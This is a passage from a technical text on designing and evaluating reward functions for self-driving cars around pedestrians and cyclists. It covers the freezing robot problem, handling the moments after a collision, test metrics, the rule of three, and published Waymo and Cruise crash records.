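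Crowds cause a particular form of over-caution that roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. The robot predicts each person's movements separately and finds that every way forward might lead to a collision, so it stays where it is. Suppose 20 people are standing along a street, and the car gives each a 2% chance of stepping out in the next few seconds. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

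If the car accepts a risk of no more than 5%, it can't move, and waiting doesn't help if new people keep arriving. Yet most people would see the car coming and stay on the pavement. If the chance of each person stepping out is 0.1% when a car approaches slowly, the total risk is only about 2%.

The prediction is at fault here because it ignores how people respond to the car. A lower collision penalty would get the car moving but also make it less careful with someone who does step out. For a learned policy, the better remedy is to train with pedestrians who react to the car.

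Over-caution can also endanger the car and the people behind it. Suppose a driver follows 10 metres behind the car at 10 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car brakes unnecessarily at 6 m/s², the driver hits it at about 28 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the driver can stop without hitting it. Training with no traffic behind the car does not expose the policy to this difference, so the simulator should include following drivers with realistic reaction times.

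Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Six of those 48 happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, but 24 happened while it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where a human driver would have stopped too.

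Counts of rear-end crashes alone don't show that caution causes them. Waymo reports 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries over 271.3 million driverless miles, compared with 169 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Such crashes make up roughly 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of the human ones, mainly because Waymo has avoided so many of the other kinds. These figures include both crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which it was hit from behind. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), separates the two. It found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were themselves rear-ended 40% less often. The second reduction may be smaller partly because Waymo's cars brake hesitantly, or simply because a car has less control over the driver behind it.

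Where the car stops also matters. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped on a crossing to yield to a cyclist. The cyclist entered against a red light, hit the car's side and suffered minor injuries. Understanding AI suggests that the car might have avoided the collision by continuing. A Zoox car stopped on a crossing for an oncoming driver, and a person on a scooter, also crossing against the light, swerved and hit its rear corner. A reward that treats every stop as safe would not penalise either stop. The designer can penalise stopping on a crossing or in a cycle lane when the car could have stopped before it.

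### After a collision

When training episodes end at a collision, the policy gets no training in what to do afterwards. Sisask and colleagues end a vehicle's episode when it hits another vehicle if its collision weight is at least half the maximum, reasoning that a real drive would end there too. Their tests use the maximum weight, and training at that setting never covered the moments after such a collision.

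On a real road, the car still has to decide whether to move after a collision, and either choice can be wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the vehicle.

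Continuing the episode after a collision would not be enough, because once the collision penalty has been deducted, the reward for progress would encourage the car to drive on. A penalty for moving while someone is under the car would counter this, and a penalty for each second that the car traps someone would encourage it to move off a trapped foot. But the policy can learn when to stay still and when to move only if it can sense where the person is and the simulator models someone lying on the ground. Many simulators represent a pedestrian as an upright box that moves along a path.

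Most designers would therefore do better with a separate procedure. After contact with a person, it would hold the car still, cut the drive power and connect a human operator who can see around and beneath the car. The tests should cover this procedure as well as the policy, with scenarios that begin just after impact.

### What to measure, and how many encounters to run

Evaluators should report results for pedestrians and cyclists separately, because a policy that yields well at crossings but passes cyclists too closely can still score well on a combined measure.

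| Measure | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Per 1,000 encounters, with those against a stationary car listed separately | The same, divided into passing, turning and following |
| Impact speed | Closing speed in each collision | The same |
| Smallest gap | Distance between the outlines of car and person, with the car's speed at that moment | Sideways gap when passing and time gap when following |
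| Yielding rate | Share of people with priority who didn't have to slow down, stop or step back | Share of turns in which a cyclist with priority didn't have to brake or swerve |
| Needless stops | Stops when nobody was crossing or about to cross | Stops, or long periods of following, when the car could have passed lawfully |
| Delay | Extra time compared with the same trip without pedestrians | The same, with time spent following listed separately |

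Impact speed has to be measured as the closing speed, because the car's own speed barely changes when it hits a pedestrian. Waymo excludes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from its change-in-speed statistics. The designer should report the worst cases as well as the average, since one impact at 50 km/h matters more than several at walking pace.

When a policy is tested on real roads, the number of miles between interventions by a safety driver also needs careful interpretation. California requires companies to report this figure, but Knox and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for how difficult the driving was or how serious the prevented outcomes would have been. A nervous safety driver who intervenes often lowers the figure, but also prevents collisions and so raises the number of miles between collisions.

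A test without collisions doesn't show that the collision rate is zero. If each encounter has a probability $p$ of a collision, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the *rule of three*, if a car completes $n$ encounters without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is about $3/n$. The limit is about 3% after 100 encounters and 0.3% after 1,000. If only 50 of those 1,000 encounters involve cyclists, the limit for cyclists is about 6%, however well the car did with other road users. A single collision raises the limit from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$.

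The rule assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the car will meet later. Running one scene 1,000 times with the same pedestrian and a policy that always responds the same way counts as only one encounter. Varying the walking speed, starting position and parked vehicles makes the runs more informative. The rule also can't correct for simulated pedestrians that behave unlike real ones.

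Testing on real roads requires long distances. Waymo's human benchmark implies one pedestrian injury crash every 2.9 million miles, so a company would need to drive nearly 9 million miles without such a crash to show a lower rate. The US averages one pedestrian death per 470 million miles, so showing a lower death rate would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

### Evidence from deployed cars

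Waymo publishes the largest crash record that lists pedestrians and cyclists separately. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts are small, but the differences are too large to be chance. If the human figures are exact, the 95% range for the reduction is about 84% to 97% for pedestrians and 74% to 94% for cyclists. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises them because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists. The human benchmark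 reflects current traffic, including drunk and distracted drivers, so the reductions don't show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful driver.

The IIHS independently reached a similar overall conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers estimated which of the crashes reported between 2021 and 2024 a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage. Tesla also redacts the event descriptions in its crash reports, according to Understanding AI.

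Injury counts leave out much of what pedestrians and cyclists experience. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it excludes a pedestrian who jumps back and falls. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* describes a video in which a Cruise car accelerated towards two women and two children on a crossing, braked briefly and swerved around them. An official from San Francisco's transport agency told the city's supervisors that it raised serious concerns. Such incidents can't be used to calculate how often the cars yield, because nobody counted the encounters in which they stopped properly.

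Regulators have also examined how driverless cars behave around children. *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation into incidents* (McCarthy, December 2025) reported that cameras had caught Waymos passing school buses in Texas while children were boarding. One school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* notes that Waymo later issued a recall over illegal behaviour around school buses.

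In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph and that a human could not have stopped as fast. NHTSA opened an investigation, which was still open in June. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Professor Billy Riggs as saying that Waymo had not been very open with its data in the preceding months.

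None of these records can be confidently attributed to a reward function. Developers seldom publish their rewards or say which parts of the car learned from one. A deployed car also relies on perception, prediction, hand-written rules and sometimes remote staff. If a car passes a school bus showing its stop signal, its reward may have no term for stopping there, or the car may have failed to recognise the signal. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes Waymos that had become more assertive and impatient with pedestrians. A lower penalty for passing close to people could cause that change, and so could better prediction of who is about to cross. Only someone with access to the system could test which explanation is right. Waymo's low injury rates also don't validate any of the published rewards.

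The incidents are still useful as test scenarios. Waymo's reply about Santa Monica concerns how hard the car braked, but a designer should also ask how fast it was going before it braked. The car was below the 25 mph limit, about 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit. Stopping distance under steady braking is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance ($17^2 - 6^2 = 253$) than stopping from 15 mph ($15^2 = 225$). With the same braking over the same distance, a car that had kept to the school-zone limit would have stopped before reaching the child. A designer can recreate the scene, score an approach at each speed, and check whether the reward favours the slower one even when no child runs out.
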